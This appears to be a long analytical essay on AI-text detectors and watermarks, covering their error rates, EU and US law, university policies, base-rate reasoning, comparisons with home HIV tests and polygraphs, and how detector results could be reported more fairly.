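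A watermark also can't show who did the thinking. Claude chooses every word of a translation, so an author who translates their own essay with Claude gets a fully marked text. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) says even proofreading may trigger a mark. Anthropic considers this less likely when the edits are light, because nearly all the words are still the author's. Watermarks would probably flag non-native speakers more often than others, as detectors do.

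### Which companies watermark text

As of early December 2026, three of the largest providers mark at least some of their text.

| Company | Text it marks | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini's app and website, and text from its developer interface | No public tool for text |
| Anthropic | Claude models from Sonnet 4.5 onward, and Opus 3, worldwide | Approved organisations |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT and Codex in the EU; elsewhere only for developers who opt in | Researchers first |

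Google DeepMind (2024) announced text watermarks for the Gemini app and website in May 2024. It was unclear whether text from the Gemini API also carried them. A reply in a thread on Google's forum, *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, later corrected an earlier answer and confirmed that it did.

Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models that support watermarks, though six of the older ones may not carry them reliably if a developer changes certain settings. Regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, independent researchers and educational organisations can apply to use the watermark checker. A university could apply, but a novelist who wanted to answer an accusation of using AI doesn't obviously qualify.

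In October, OpenAI announced a plan to watermark ChatGPT text in the EU and offer an opt-in for its API (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*). OpenAI calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*. Essays that students in the US get from ChatGPT will normally have no watermark, so the plan does little for the American schools where many of the disputes arise.

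The absence of a watermark is only weak evidence that a person wrote the text. Suppose that half of all AI essays come from tools that don't mark text, and that the check catches 80% of the rest. It would miss 60% of AI essays. If an essay initially had a 10% chance of being AI-written, a clean result would lower that only to about 6%.

A watermark would be more useful as a second check on a text that a detector has flagged. Detectors respond to style and watermark tests respond to a secret key, so their mistakes are unrelated and a reader can multiply their likelihood ratios. If a detector's flag put the odds that a text was AI-generated at 10 to 1, finding a watermark with a likelihood ratio of 80 would raise them to 800 to 1.

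### What the law requires

Bender would have required watermarks at the source, with large penalties for anyone who set up a system without them. OpenAI dropped an earlier watermarking plan after almost 30% of ChatGPT users in a company survey said they would use the product less, according to Search Engine Journal. A company that marks its text while its rivals don't can expect to lose customers, so companies might not do it voluntarily. A rule for everyone would prevent that loss.

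Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to make AI-generated text identifiable by machine. The rule has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to older ones since 2 December, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The code is a voluntary guide to complying with the law. About 190 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral, had signed it by the end of July, according to the Commission.

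According to *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a summary by the law firm Freshfields, companies that sign must watermark free-form text of more than 200 tokens and offer a way to detect the mark, in principle free of charge. By 2 February 2027, their detection systems must also work together, for example through one shared tool, so that users needn't check with each company separately.

A separate part of Article 50 requires people who publish AI text to label it if it informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper with editors can therefore publish AI text without a label, and the rule doesn't cover school essays or novels. California's AI Transparency Act requires large AI companies to mark images, video and audio, but not text.

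On 2 December, the day the transition period ended, Byrne (2026) reported in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* that the public still had no effective way to check text. Scott Aaronson, who proposed this kind of watermark while working at OpenAI in 2022, was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" by the lack of tools.

Even with better tools, anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own computer and leave out the step that adds the watermark. Bender's penalties couldn't easily prevent this. Students looking for the quickest way to finish an essay probably won't bother, but commercial sellers of disguised text will.

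### Drafts, interviews and exams

Process evidence, such as drafts and version histories, shows how someone made a text, which is closer to what most rules are about. Its advantage is that an innocent writer can provide it. The Caine Prize used it to help clear its winner, and NeurIPS demanded it from the authors it gave a chance to reply.

Version history doesn't always persuade teachers. One person in Gaba and De Cristofaro's collection had shown a teacher the version history of a Google document and wrote, "he still does not believe me". The teacher may have had a reason, since people can retype a chatbot's answer by hand. But writers can't know what evidence to keep unless their institution has said in advance what would be enough. Another teacher in the study said the task was only to "prove the student didn't write it". That sensibly removes the need to identify the software, but it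 still requires proof.

Collecting the evidence also intrudes on people's privacy. A version history can show that a student worked at three in the morning, and it preserves sentences the student deleted. If a school requires histories from everyone, it collects these details mostly from honest students. A detector needs only the finished text, although the school has to send that text to an outside company.

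Gaba and De Cristofaro want schools to use staged drafts, in-class writing and oral defences of written work instead of relying on detectors. Their study doesn't test any of these, but the case for oral defences is strong where an essay is meant to teach students something, because they show whether a student has learned the argument, whoever wrote the essay.

The main drawback of questioning students about their essays is the time it takes. With 150 students, a ten-minute conversation about each essay takes 25 hours per assignment. Questioning a random tenth of them for each assignment takes two and a half hours, and a student who cheats on five assignments still has a 41% chance of being called in at least once. Oral exams can also disadvantage students who are shy, stammer or speak the language less well than they write it. Writing in class avoids that problem, but it can't test whether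 someone can research a subject for three weeks and revise what they wrote.

None of this transfers easily to publishing. A novelist may be able to talk well about a book that a chatbot drafted, so an interview proves less than it does in a classroom. A publisher can at least require authors by contract to keep their drafts. Someone reading a stranger's post or a product review can't ask for drafts or an interview, and without a detector would have to rely on their own judgment.

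## Is a detector's fallibility a reason to withhold it?

OpenAI and several universities gave up AI-text detectors in 2023, mainly because the tools made too many mistakes. The best detectors now make far fewer, so their fallibility alone is a weak reason to withhold them. There are stronger objections, some of which would apply even to a detector that never made a mistake. These are objections to punishing people because of a flag, and hardly affect the case for using flags to decide what to examine more closely.

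### Why institutions gave detectors up

OpenAI released its classifier on 31 January 2023, two months after ChatGPT. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) reports that, in a set of English texts, it correctly identified 26% of the AI-written ones and wrongly flagged 9% of the human-written ones. The company released it anyway, to learn "whether imperfect tools like this one are useful". It warned that the classifier was very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters and sometimes wrong with high confidence, and that nobody should use it as a primary decision-making tool. On 20 July it withdrew the classifier because of its low accuracy. It had not released another by May 2026, according to The Young Reporter, a student publication in Hong Kong.

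OpenAI's classifier flagged AI text only 2.9 times as often as human text. If a text had a 10% chance of being AI-written, a flag raised that to 24% and a clean result lowered it to 8%. Even a user who followed every warning would have learned very little, so nobody lost much when OpenAI took it down.

Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's detector the following month. Turnitin had turned the feature on that April with less than a day's notice, and at first gave customers no way to disable it. Vanderbilt's *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We're Disabling Turnitin's AI Detector* (2023) applied Turnitin's claimed false positive rate of 1% to the 75,000 papers the university had submitted in 2022, which came to about 750 wrongly flagged papers a year. The estimate was fair because ChatGPT came out only at the end of 2022, so students must have written nearly all of those papers themselves.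 Vanderbilt also objected that Turnitin didn't explain how the detector worked, that detectors were more likely to flag non-native speakers, and that using other companies' tools would put student data at risk.

According to its *Automatic Detection of AI Writing*, Montclair State University dropped Turnitin's detector in November 2023 over false positives, after Michigan State, Northwestern and others had made similar decisions.

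The University of Texas at Austin has given two different reasons for restricting detectors. It first said that Turnitin's detector wasn't accurate enough, according to *There's Something in the Water at University of Texas, Austin*, an issue of The Cheat Sheet, a newsletter about academic cheating. Its current rules, in *AI Detection Software Guidance*, don't mention error rates. Staff may not run student work through any outside software, including detectors, unless the university has a contract with the vendor. This rule applies regardless of a detector's accuracy. The stated concerns include security, privacy and students' copyright in their essays. Instructors who buy a detector with their own credit card won't be reimbursed and may be personally liable for damages.

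### Which of those reasons still hold

Vanderbilt's estimate no longer applies to the best detectors. At Pangram's published false positive rate, 75,000 human-written papers would produce about three false flags. Even at the highest plausible rate from the largest outside test, they would produce 27. A university that has only Turnitin can still make a weaker version of Vanderbilt's argument, since the 0.51% rate that Emi quotes for Turnitin would produce about 380 false flags.

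Turnitin may be doing better than that by now. Whitcomb quotes a 2026 paper in which Turnitin, Copyleaks and Pangram found no AI text in the fully human papers. A study of 160 genuine student assignments, mentioned by Do, also found no false positives. But zero false positives in 160 texts is still consistent with a false positive rate of almost 2%, which is worse than the rate that deterred Vanderbilt.

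Vanderbilt also predicted that detection would become harder as AI tools became more common and advanced. But when more of the essays are AI-generated, a flag is more likely to be right. The best detectors can also still identify text from newer models, at least with ordinary prompts.

The objections about hidden methods and privacy remain. Nobody can inspect the network that produces a flag, and a school that uses a detector has to send its students' work to another company. A contract can deal with the privacy problem, as the Texas rules recognise.

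Evasion is a better reason to withhold detectors than it was in 2023. Karr and colleagues found that the detectors they tested often flagged human drafts polished with AI but missed humanized AI text, which they call a catch-22. A university can forbid all AI editing, which denies legitimate help to novices and people writing in a second language, or it can permit some editing and enforce the rule with a tool that often flags permitted help and misses disguised cheating.

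Most universities that refuse detectors today know the tools have improved. The University of Kentucky's teaching centre, CELT, accepts that some detectors mostly work on unmodified AI text, but still recommends against using any to assess students. It argues that a university owes its students more than other users of detectors owe the people they check. It also worries about an atmosphere of suspicion and about staff treating a detector's score as more objective than it is. A Boise State University committee concluded in *AI Detection Tools in Higher Education* (2026) that detectors add too little value to justify adopting them or using their output as evidence of misconduct.

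### The case for discouraging detectors

Seven Australian educators make the most thorough argument against detectors. In *Heads we win, tails you lose*, Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues (2026) call for schools and universities to stop using them altogether. They accept that spam filters and medical tests are useful despite their mistakes, but argue that the results of those tests can be checked. A person can open a message that the spam filter caught and see whether it is spam. A flagged essay can't be checked this way, because nothing outside the text conclusively shows who wrote it.

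A flagged student has no sure way to prove innocence. Drafts help, but Bassett and colleagues note that AI agents can now write and revise a document over time, leaving a history like a person's. As such agents spread, honest students' drafts will count for less. Bassett and colleagues also say that a university shouldn't penalise a student for lacking drafts it never asked for in advance. Some NeurIPS authors similarly lacked drafts they hadn't been asked in advance to keep.

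Staff who look for confirmation that a flagged essay is AI-generated usually find it. They search for em dashes and stock phrases, run the essay through a second detector, or compare it with the student's earlier work. Bassett and colleagues regard all this as confirmation bias. They are right about the stock phrases, which add little evidence because the detector has already responded to the text's style. Their comparison of agreement between detectors to agreement between phrenologists is less convincing, because detectors that work in different ways can make nearly independent mistakes.

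Many universities decide misconduct cases on the balance of probabilities, meaning that to rule against a student, they must find it more likely than not that the student broke the rules. Bassett and colleagues argue that detector results can never meet this standard, even combined with other indicators, because nobody knows what share of essays are AI-generated. In their example, a detector's flags are right 97.5% of the time if 30% of essays are AI-generated, but 47.6% of the time if 1% are.

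But a university doesn't need to know exactly what share of papers are AI-generated to apply the standard. In this example, a flag is more likely right than wrong whenever that share is above about 1.1%. Do cites a 2026 survey in which 12% of British undergraduates said they had put AI-generated text directly into assessed work, up from 3% in 2024. The survey counted students rather than essays, but it suggests a share above 1.1% unless most of those students do it very rarely. For the best detectors, the threshold is only about 0.01%.

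This reply leaves two parts of the objection unanswered. First, the standard applies to misconduct, but a flag only concerns wording. Second, the calculation depends partly on how many other students cheat, so the same essay with the same result could count as misconduct in one course and not in another. Many people would find that unfair even if the probabilities were exactly right.

Bassett and colleagues also doubt the published error rates. Turnitin tested its detector on 700,000 papers from before 2019, but today's students read a lot of AI text and may have picked up its habits. This is a good objection, but universities could address it by testing detectors on essays that students write under supervision. Hao (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, notes that supervised exams supply large amounts of authentic human writing, which makes error rates much easier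 to measure. Exam essays differ from coursework, but they would at least show whether current students' prose is flagged more often than the older papers.

These critics would object even to a detector with no false positives. In their example, it correctly flags 23 of 50 reports but misses another 11 that are entirely AI-generated. The students caught are those with less skill or worse tools, so in effect they are punished for using AI clumsily.

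People also ignore the warnings that come with detectors. Requarth notes that Turnitin's documentation says a result shouldn't be the sole basis for action against a student. Originality's terms forbid using its output for any purpose that could materially affect a person, including decisions about education and employment, which leaves a university very little it could do with the product. Yet Times Higher Education's *Universities must help shut down the illicit AI detection economy* reports that some universities have set score thresholds above which disciplinary action may follow. Bassett and colleagues cite Geneva College, which investigates any paper scoring at least 25% on Turnitin's indicator, and Brewton-Parker Christian University, where students are responsible for proving that their work is original, so that an investigation comes close to a conviction.

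Detector companies also profit from alarm about AI writing. Requarth notes that Pangram's employees co-wrote the study of American newspapers and that its chief executive urged publishers to moderate AI content strictly. Worried publishers buy subscriptions, and worried authors pay to check that their books won't be flagged. This financial interest is a good reason to distrust a company's advice on how much anyone needs its product, but a poor reason to doubt the product's accuracy, which several outside groups have now measured.

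### The case against withholding them

Every test makes mistakes, including smoke alarms, so fallibility alone is not enough to rule out detectors. The harm that mistakes do matters more, and it depends on how people act on the results. When VeryFinePrint uses a flag to decide which romance novel to look at first, a false positive wastes a few minutes. A publisher that cancels a book because of one can end the author's career. A university can let staff use flags to choose which students to talk to, but forbid them to punish students because of a flag.

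Critics can reply that this separation fails in practice, since institutions already have such rules and people still break them. The main practical disagreement between the two sides is probably over how well rules on use work, and the evidence is mixed. Reagle gave students notice and required version histories from everyone, while the NeurIPS chairs rejected 178 papers without appeal. Getting a university to follow a rule seems easier than getting thousands of strangers on social media to follow one.

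Undetected AI text also does harm. Whitcomb's charge of fraud applies whether or not the writing is good. Readers who want to know a person's thoughts don't get them, and honest writers have to compete with people who produce a novel in an afternoon. In the example of the 50 reports, 16 students did their own work. Without a detector, they would be graded alongside 34 students who submitted AI reports. With the detector, only 11 of those 34 would go undetected. That is still unfair to the honest students, but much less so, and it is odd to treat the 11 missed reports as a reason to let all 34 through.

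People will still judge texts if they have no detector. Vanderbilt rejected a 1% error rate and, in the same announcement, advised instructors to ask whether an essay matched the student's earlier style. Nobody knows the error rate of that method, and readers without much chatbot experience have wrongly flagged about half of human-written articles as AI-generated. Vanderbilt's better suggestions were to look for invented sources, which are misconduct whether the student or a chatbot invented them, and to talk to the student.

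Hao, a researcher at ETS, which runs the GRE, argued in March 2026 against overreacting to detectors' faults. Hao thinks the calls for bans came partly from the 2023 finding of bias against non-native speakers, which rested on a small set of essays. Hao helped build the GRE detectors that showed no such bias. Cars also cause accidents, Hao argues, and societies regulate them rather than ban them. Hao says institutions should agree on shared rules instead of leaving each instructor to decide, explain the rules to students, and train the people who use the tools. Hao also recommends that teachers set some writing in class to compare with work done at home.

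This argument is strongest for supervised exams, the setting Hao knows best, where the questions are fixed and the organisers can record every keystroke. Hao says reliable detection in open environments remains unsolved, and most disputes arise there. Hao's tests also show that detectors need a lot of upkeep. Simple detectors trained on essays by older GPT models generalised poorly to GPT-5, while one trained on essays by all the models tested did well.

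The comparison with cars also implies requirements beyond training. Drivers need a licence and insurance, and they pay when they hurt someone. Anyone can run a stranger's work through a detector and post the result, usually without paying anything if it is wrong. So the comparison supports regulating detectors more than it supports leaving them as they are.

### Weighing a false accusation against a miss

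The weighing of harms that decides whether a penalty is justified also shows which other uses can tolerate a detector's mistakes. Let p be the probability that a text is AI-generated, C the cost of a false accusation, and M the cost of letting an AI text pass. Acting against the writer has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, because it does harm only if the writer is innocent. Doing nothing has an expected cost of p × M. Acting is therefore better when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × C, or

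p > C ÷ (C + M)

If a false accusation is 99 times as bad as a miss, the accuser needs a probability above 99 ÷ 100, or 99%.

The table applies the rule to five uses. The cost ratios are illustrative, and people will reasonably choose different ones. The last three columns give the share of all texts, flagged or not, that would have to be AI-generated for a flag to reach the required probability. They cover three detectors: OpenAI's 2023 classifier, a middling detector that flags AI text 90 times as often as human text, and one that flags AI text 9,900 times as often, which is roughly what outside tests support for Pangram on ordinary AI text.

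| Action after a flag | C ÷ M | Probability needed | OpenAI's 2023 classifier | Middling detector | Very good detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderator checks this book first | 0.1 | 9% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| Reader skips a post | 1 | 50% | 26% | 1.1% | 0.01% |
| Teacher asks a student to explain an essay | 4 | 80% | 58% | 4% | 0.04% |
| University records misconduct | 99 | 99% | 97% | 52% | 1% |
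| Publisher cancels a novel | 1,000 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 92% | 9% |

OpenAI's classifier was useful for little beyond deciding what to read first. The middling detector can justify a conversation in most classes but almost never a punishment. The very good detector passes every row except perhaps the last, since a publisher probably doesn't think that as many as 9% of its novels are AI-generated. Research on totals, such as the share of newspaper articles with AI text, passes with any of the three detectors if the researcher corrects for errors, because nobody is accused and C is close to zero.

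But in most courses, meeting the 99% requirement for misconduct is misleading, because p is only the probability that a model produced the wording. If a course lets students polish drafts with a chatbot, and more than 1% of the correctly flagged essays are polished drafts, even a perfect detector fails the requirement. A flag alone can meet it only where the rules forbid any AI wording, as they did in the admissions programme in Isley's study.

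The balance of probabilities requires a probability of 50%, which is what the rule gives when C equals M. A university that uses this standard treats a wrongful finding as no worse than a missed cheat. Few students would agree, and presumably Bassett and colleagues wouldn't either. They would have a better case against detectors if they asked for a higher standard instead of arguing that detectors can't meet this one.

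The rule also leaves out the option of gathering more evidence. Suppose that a flag is 99.9% likely to be right and that a wrongful punishment does 99 times as much harm as a missed cheat (C = 99M). Punishing at once then has an expected harm of 0.1% × 99M, or about a tenth of M. If a conversation would reveal the mistake, it is worth having when its burden is smaller than that, as it nearly always is for anything as serious as a misconduct finding.

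An academic named Lin told The Young Reporter that even an error rate of 0.01% "is a lot" in a school. At a university that scans 100,000 human-written papers a year, that rate would produce ten false flags. This is tolerable if each flag leads only to an unnecessary conversation, but not if it leads to a wrongful finding of misconduct.

The formula doesn't account for who gains from an accusation and who bears its cost. Someone who posts a screenshot accusing a novelist gets the attention, while the novelist bears nearly all of C. The accuser will therefore act at a much lower probability of AI use than would be best overall. This is a stronger reason for outside rules on public accusations than the detectors' error rates.

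### A test that regulators approved

Regulators have approved fallible tests before. In July 2012 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the sale of the OraQuick In-Home HIV Test, the first rapid HIV test that people could buy and read at home. The FDA (2012) expected it to miss one infected person in 12 and to give a false positive to one uninfected person in 5,000. The kit includes this information in a booklet, which states that 8 of 96 infected people reported a negative result.

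The FDA had long resisted home HIV tests. It received the first application about 24 years earlier, according to Fortune's *The quiet scandal of the HIV home test kit* (2012). In 1996 it approved a compromise in which people collected blood at home, a laboratory tested it, and a service gave them the result with counselling (FDA, 1996). When the agency considered a full home test in 2005, an official raised the concern that people who learned their result alone might become suicidal (The Advocate, 2005). The worry was how untrained users would react to a result, which is also the main worry about detectors.

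American Medical News' *FDA approves in-home HIV test that gives results within an hour* (2012) reports that the FDA required the manufacturer to show that ordinary people could follow the instructions, interpret the results and get follow-up care, and that doing so took seven years.

The test was also less accurate when people used it on themselves. *Orasure In-Home HIV Test Gets Unanimous Approval Recommendation* (Horn, 2012) reports that it caught about 93% of infections in the trial, compared with 99% for the professional version. The true figure could have been as low as 87%, well short of the 95% that the FDA's advisers had historically required. The advisers still voted 17 to 0 in favor of the test. The FDA expected that almost 3 million people a year would use it, that about 45,000 would learn they were infected, and that about 3,800 infected people would get a false negative. Most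 of the people who would use the home test would otherwise not have been tested.

At one false positive in 5,000, those 3 million users would also include about 600 people who tested positive without being infected, so about 99% of positive results would be right. The FDA still tells people who test positive that they may not be infected and should have a medical test to confirm the result. A flag from a very good detector is about as reliable in an ordinary class, but many people treat it as conclusive.

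AI-text detectors differ from home HIV tests in ways that mostly support the detectors' critics. A laboratory can confirm an HIV infection but not who wrote an essay. People also choose to take the home test and learn the result in private, whereas someone other than the writer usually runs a detector and may publish the result. The comparison fits best when writers scan their own work. An essay can also be partly written by AI, while a person either has HIV or doesn't. And unlike makers of home HIV tests, detector companies don't have to test how customers interpret results before selling the product.

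HEPI's *Catching the wrong students* (2026) would bring British universities a little closer to the FDA's approach. It proposes that they suspend detection as a primary basis for misconduct cases until someone independent has validated their tools. It also recommends national guidance that a score alone can't justify discipline. The proposed validation would only need to cover the detector's accuracy, whereas the FDA also asked how people used the result.

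### A test that Congress restricted

American law treats the lie detector much more strictly. Under the *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988*, most private employers may not require, request or suggest that a worker take a lie detector test, or use the results of one. The ban covers any device used to judge a person's honesty, however accurate it is.

The US Employee Polygraph Protection Act has exceptions for governments, security firms and companies that handle controlled drugs. Any other private employer may ask a worker to take a polygraph test while investigating a theft or similar loss, but only if the worker had access to the property and the employer explains in writing why it reasonably suspects them. The employer can't dismiss anyone over the results without additional supporting evidence. Before acting, it must interview the worker about the results and give them the examiner's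 conclusions, the questions and the charts. The examiner can't make the results public.

These conditions would suit detectors well. Requiring suspicion before testing raises the share of guilty people among those tested, which makes a positive result more reliable. Having to share the results and hold an interview would have given the rejected NeurIPS authors a hearing. A ban on publishing results would have stopped many of the public accusations of 2026.

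AI-text detectors differ from polygraphs in how well their accuracy can be tested and in whether people can refuse them. Researchers can test a detector on millions of texts that people certainly wrote, because the texts predate ChatGPT, but nobody has a comparable collection of true and false statements from workers whose jobs were at stake. Weak evidence of accuracy is therefore a much better reason to restrict the polygraph than to restrict the best detectors. The polygraph law also relies on the worker's right to refuse the test or stop it at any time. Published writers can't refuse a scan, because the detector needs only their text. Any similar protection for writers would have to restrict what people do with the result.

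## Can better presentation keep users from being misled?

A detector's report can prevent some common misreadings, for example by showing confidence separately from the share of text flagged, or by giving no score for very short passages. Most companies already publish the caveats users need, but in model cards and terms of service that few people who see a screenshot will open. No published experiment seems to have tested whether a better report leads people to fairer decisions about a flagged writer. Research on other automated advice suggests that some obvious improvements, such as adding explanations, can make people trust wrong answers more.

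### What a report could show

| Feature of the report | Misreading it corrects | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A confidence level, separate from the share of text flagged | "100% AI" means 100% certain | The level may itself be unreliable |
| An "inconclusive" result | Every text must be one or the other | Readers may still take it as a hint of guilt |
| A minimum length | A verdict on a paragraph is as good as one on an essay | Users can pad a short text |
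| The false positive rate for that kind of text | One headline rate covers everything | People mistake it for the chance that the flag is wrong |
| A likelihood ratio | The false positive rate is the chance that the flag is wrong | The user still has to estimate the base rate |
| The passages behind the verdict | The verdict comes from nowhere and nobody can question it | A plausible reason can make a wrong verdict more convincing |

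Marina Adami, a journalist, tested Pangram for the Reuters Institute with a short answer written by ChatGPT. Pangram labeled it "100% AI generated" with low confidence. The verdict was right, but anyone who repeated only the percentage would have left out the warning. GPTZero rates its confidence in each verdict as low, medium or high. Isley and colleagues found that accepting its less confident "AI" verdicts barely raised the error rate on old admissions essays, but also accepting its less confident "mixed" verdicts raised it about tenfold. A confidence level is therefore most useful beside a "mixed" verdict.

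ProudlyHuman, an Australian company that certifies writing as human-made, reports inconclusive results well. It combines several detectors, has a person review unclear cases and lets applicants appeal. Its co-founder Alan Finkel says that the company tells those who fail that it "could not confirm" that a person wrote the text, because they may have failed for the wrong reasons. Pangram 3.3 had no "inconclusive" category. On the scale that Masrour and colleagues describe, a score up to 0.25 meant human, 0.25 to 0.5 meant lightly AI-assisted, 0.5 to 0.75 meant moderately AI-assisted, and anything from 0.75 meant AI. If the program was unsure about a passage, the score presumably fell in the middle, and the user read that the text was AI-assisted.

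A recent dispute shows why the false positive rate for each kind of text matters. In early December 2026, a literary blog reported that Pangram had classified two winners of Canada's CBC literary prizes, a short story and a poem, as 100% AI. Both writers deny using AI. Pangram 3.3 wrongly flagged 0.01% of long creative prose and 0.49% of poems. If 5% of prize entries were AI-generated and the detector caught 99% of them, about one in 500 flagged stories would be a mistake, compared with about one in 12 flagged poems. The newer version may do better on poetry, but identical labels can still differ greatly in reliability.

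Printing the false positive rate isn't enough to keep users from being misled. VeryFinePrint, a careful user who ran a useful test of the tool, committed the prosecutor's fallacy by taking the false positive rate of one in 10,000 as the chance that a person wrote a flagged text. If only 1% of the texts were AI-generated, that chance would be about one in 100. A likelihood ratio avoids the mistake, though most readers would need an example to understand it.

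### Texts that people and models wrote together

Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, warned users in December that many of them seemed to think the tool was perfectly accurate. 송 (2026), in *팬그램 CEO, 사람 글 오탐은 1만 건에 1건이지만 혼합 글은 65.17%만 맞혔다*, reports that in the company's own tests, Pangram classified 65.17% of mixed texts as mixed, almost 28% as human and about 7% as fully AI. When human and AI sentences alternated, it labelled 75% of the tokens correctly.

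Suppose a magazine receives 500 texts written by people, 200 written by AI and 300 that mix the two, and that Pangram correctly classifies all the human and AI texts.

| Label | Human texts | Mixed texts | AI texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 500 | 84 | 0 |
| Mixed | 0 | 195 | 0 |
| AI | 0 | 21 | 200 |

About one in ten texts labelled "AI" would be partly human, and one in seven labelled "human" would contain AI text. A false positive rate of zero does not prevent either error, because that rate is calculated only from texts that people wrote alone. A detector's report could print this breakdown beside each label, based on the best available guess about the mix of texts.

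Spero was replying to the programmer Eric S. Raymond. LessWrong, a forum for essays on reasoning and AI, had rejected a post by Raymond after Pangram's automatic check found AI text in it. Raymond said he had used AI only for research and had written the post himself. He said Pangram's labels were almost the reverse of the truth and called the tool useless. One post, with only its author's account of how it was written, can't show that the tool is useless. But Spero partly conceded the point. According to EconoTimes' *Pangram CEO Says AI Detector Struggles With Mixed Human-AI Text* (2026), he said bullet points in the document may have led the detector to overestimate the share of AI text.

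Pangram's model card for version 3.3 already listed bullet points among the inputs prone to false positives. A warning on the result itself, such as "much of this text is in lists, which this detector often misjudges", would have reached LessWrong's moderators when they needed it.

Raymond's way of working may also have mattered. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Pangram 4.1 judged the prose correctly in 99.9% of documents where a person supplied both the words and the ideas, but in only 96.0% where a person wrote up a model's ideas. Some of the people writing up a model's ideas may have picked up its phrasing too, so not every error is necessarily a plain mistake. A detector can't determine which way a writer worked, but its report could give both rates and let the user find out which applies.

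### One result, rewritten

Suppose that Pangram 4 flags the whole of a 1,500-word student essay, and the page shows "100% AI-generated, high confidence". With the evidence now available, a properly qualified report would read something like this:

> There is strong evidence that a language model produced most of this wording. The 100% is the share of the text that the detector flagged, not the probability that the verdict is right. The detector flags AI-generated text at least 2,750 times as often as text that people write without AI. If one in ten essays like this one is AI-generated, at most about one flag in 300 is a mistake. If one in 1,000 is, up to about one flag in four is a mistake. We estimated these rates from web pages, not student essays, and they don't cover drafts that a person wrote and a chatbot polished, which the detector may also flag. You can't tell from this result whose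 ideas these are or whether the writer broke a rule, so it would be best to ask the writer about the essay and look at any drafts before deciding anything.

The heading matters most because it is the part people will screenshot. Its claim is about wording, and it presents the result as evidence. The lower figure of 2,750 is a cautious estimate from the largest outside test, so a company with a bigger test of student essays could replace it with a better one.

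A clean result needs rewording too. "100% human" would become "the detector found no AI text", with a note on what it tends to miss. Alexios Mantzarlis of Indicator created 588 AI samples to exploit weaknesses he had found in Pangram, such as rhyme, repetition and archaic language, and Pangram labelled 86% of them human. Miss rates also vary by language. According to eesel AI, Pangram 4 misses about 0.3% of AI text in English and 5.3% in Urdu, so a teacher checking Urdu text who relies on the headline figure will trust clean results too much.

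### The sellers' own warnings

Companies already disclose much of this, but in places few customers will see. Pangram lists unsuitable inputs on its model card. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* describes the most recent card, for version 4.1, dated 19 October 2026. Turnitin warns in its documentation against relying on a flag alone.

Pangram's advice to teachers, given in Spero (2025), *What happens when an AI detector makes a mistake?*, is humane. He tells them to ask the student about AI use with humility, look at version histories and have the student describe how they wrote the essay. If the student denies using AI but can't prove it, the teacher can still give them the benefit of the doubt and ask them to keep records in future. But he advises escalating if the student's work keeps getting flagged, because he considers the odds of several mistakes minuscule. That is true only if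 the errors are independent. A student whose natural style resembles a chatbot's could be flagged repeatedly, and could do everything the teacher asks and still end up in front of a disciplinary panel.

Originality's terms are the strictest. They bar uses that could materially affect someone, and they forbid relying on the output as "a sole source of truth", as Requarth quotes them. A publisher who used the product to reject a manuscript would apparently breach them. Such terms protect the company from liability but do little for a writer, who never agreed to them and may never learn that a scan took place. The company's chief executive, John Gillham, said publicly during the CBC dispute that he had scanned 35 stories shortlisted for the prize since 2020 and that only the disputed winner came out as likely AI. That comparison is useful evidence, but it could also have a serious material effect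 on the winner.

Pangram's documents are also more cautious than its conduct. In 2024 Spero co-wrote the *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, which warns against relying on the detector alone in academic cases. Two years later he was posting scans of a named journalist's articles. Requarth remarks that the result was apparently good enough to ruin a career, though not to discipline a student, and leaves open whether the posts were a sincere crusade against AI slop or a clever marketing campaign.

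In Pangram's defence, Spero says it picks up signals much deeper than surface style, and that only a language model makes such choices effortlessly. The detector has also improved greatly since the 2024 statement, when its published false positive rate was 0.19%. Spero sees the public accusations as part of a larger cause. In CJR's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026), he asks why anyone should read a newsletter that its author didn't bother to write.

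Better accuracy answers only part of the objection, because even a correct flag doesn't show how the journalist worked or what the newspaper allowed. Someone posting the scan could have asked them first. GamesBeat's *Why Pangram believes AI-authorship scandals are losing their marketing value* reports that Pangram is shifting its marketing away from such scandals because Spero expects people to become less shocked by AI writing. That is a commercial decision, and the company could reverse it if scandals became useful for marketing again.

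### What the law asks of sellers

Companies that sell detectors in the United States must have evidence for their accuracy claims. In April 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, announced a case against Workado, which had advertised its detector as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing found 53% accuracy on general-purpose text, about the same as a coin toss, and that Workado had trained the underlying model to classify only academic writing. The final order, issued in August 2025, bars Workado from claiming that its detectors are effective unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes the claim. The company must also keep that evidence, notify customers and report to the FTC on its compliance.

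The order binds only Workado, but the law behind it applies to its competitors. Workado had presented an accuracy figure for one kind of text as a claim about all text. Pangram advertises 99.98% accuracy, according to the Reuters Institute. Outside tests support a figure close to that for purely human text and ordinary AI text, but in the imagined magazine above, where 30% of submissions were mixed, accuracy would be about 90%. An honest advertiser would specify which texts the figure covers.

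The FTC's approach applies only to how detectors are sold. It doesn't require a company to print an error rate beside each verdict, and it doesn't help a customer who reads an accurate report carelessly.

### Scanning posts on Substack

In July 2026 the newsletter platform Substack built Pangram into its product so any reader can scan a post. The reader then sees a percentage for how much of the writing is AI or human, according to 404 Media's *Substackers Say New AI Detection Tool Is a Witch Hunt*. 404 Media discloses that Pangram once bought an advertisement from it.

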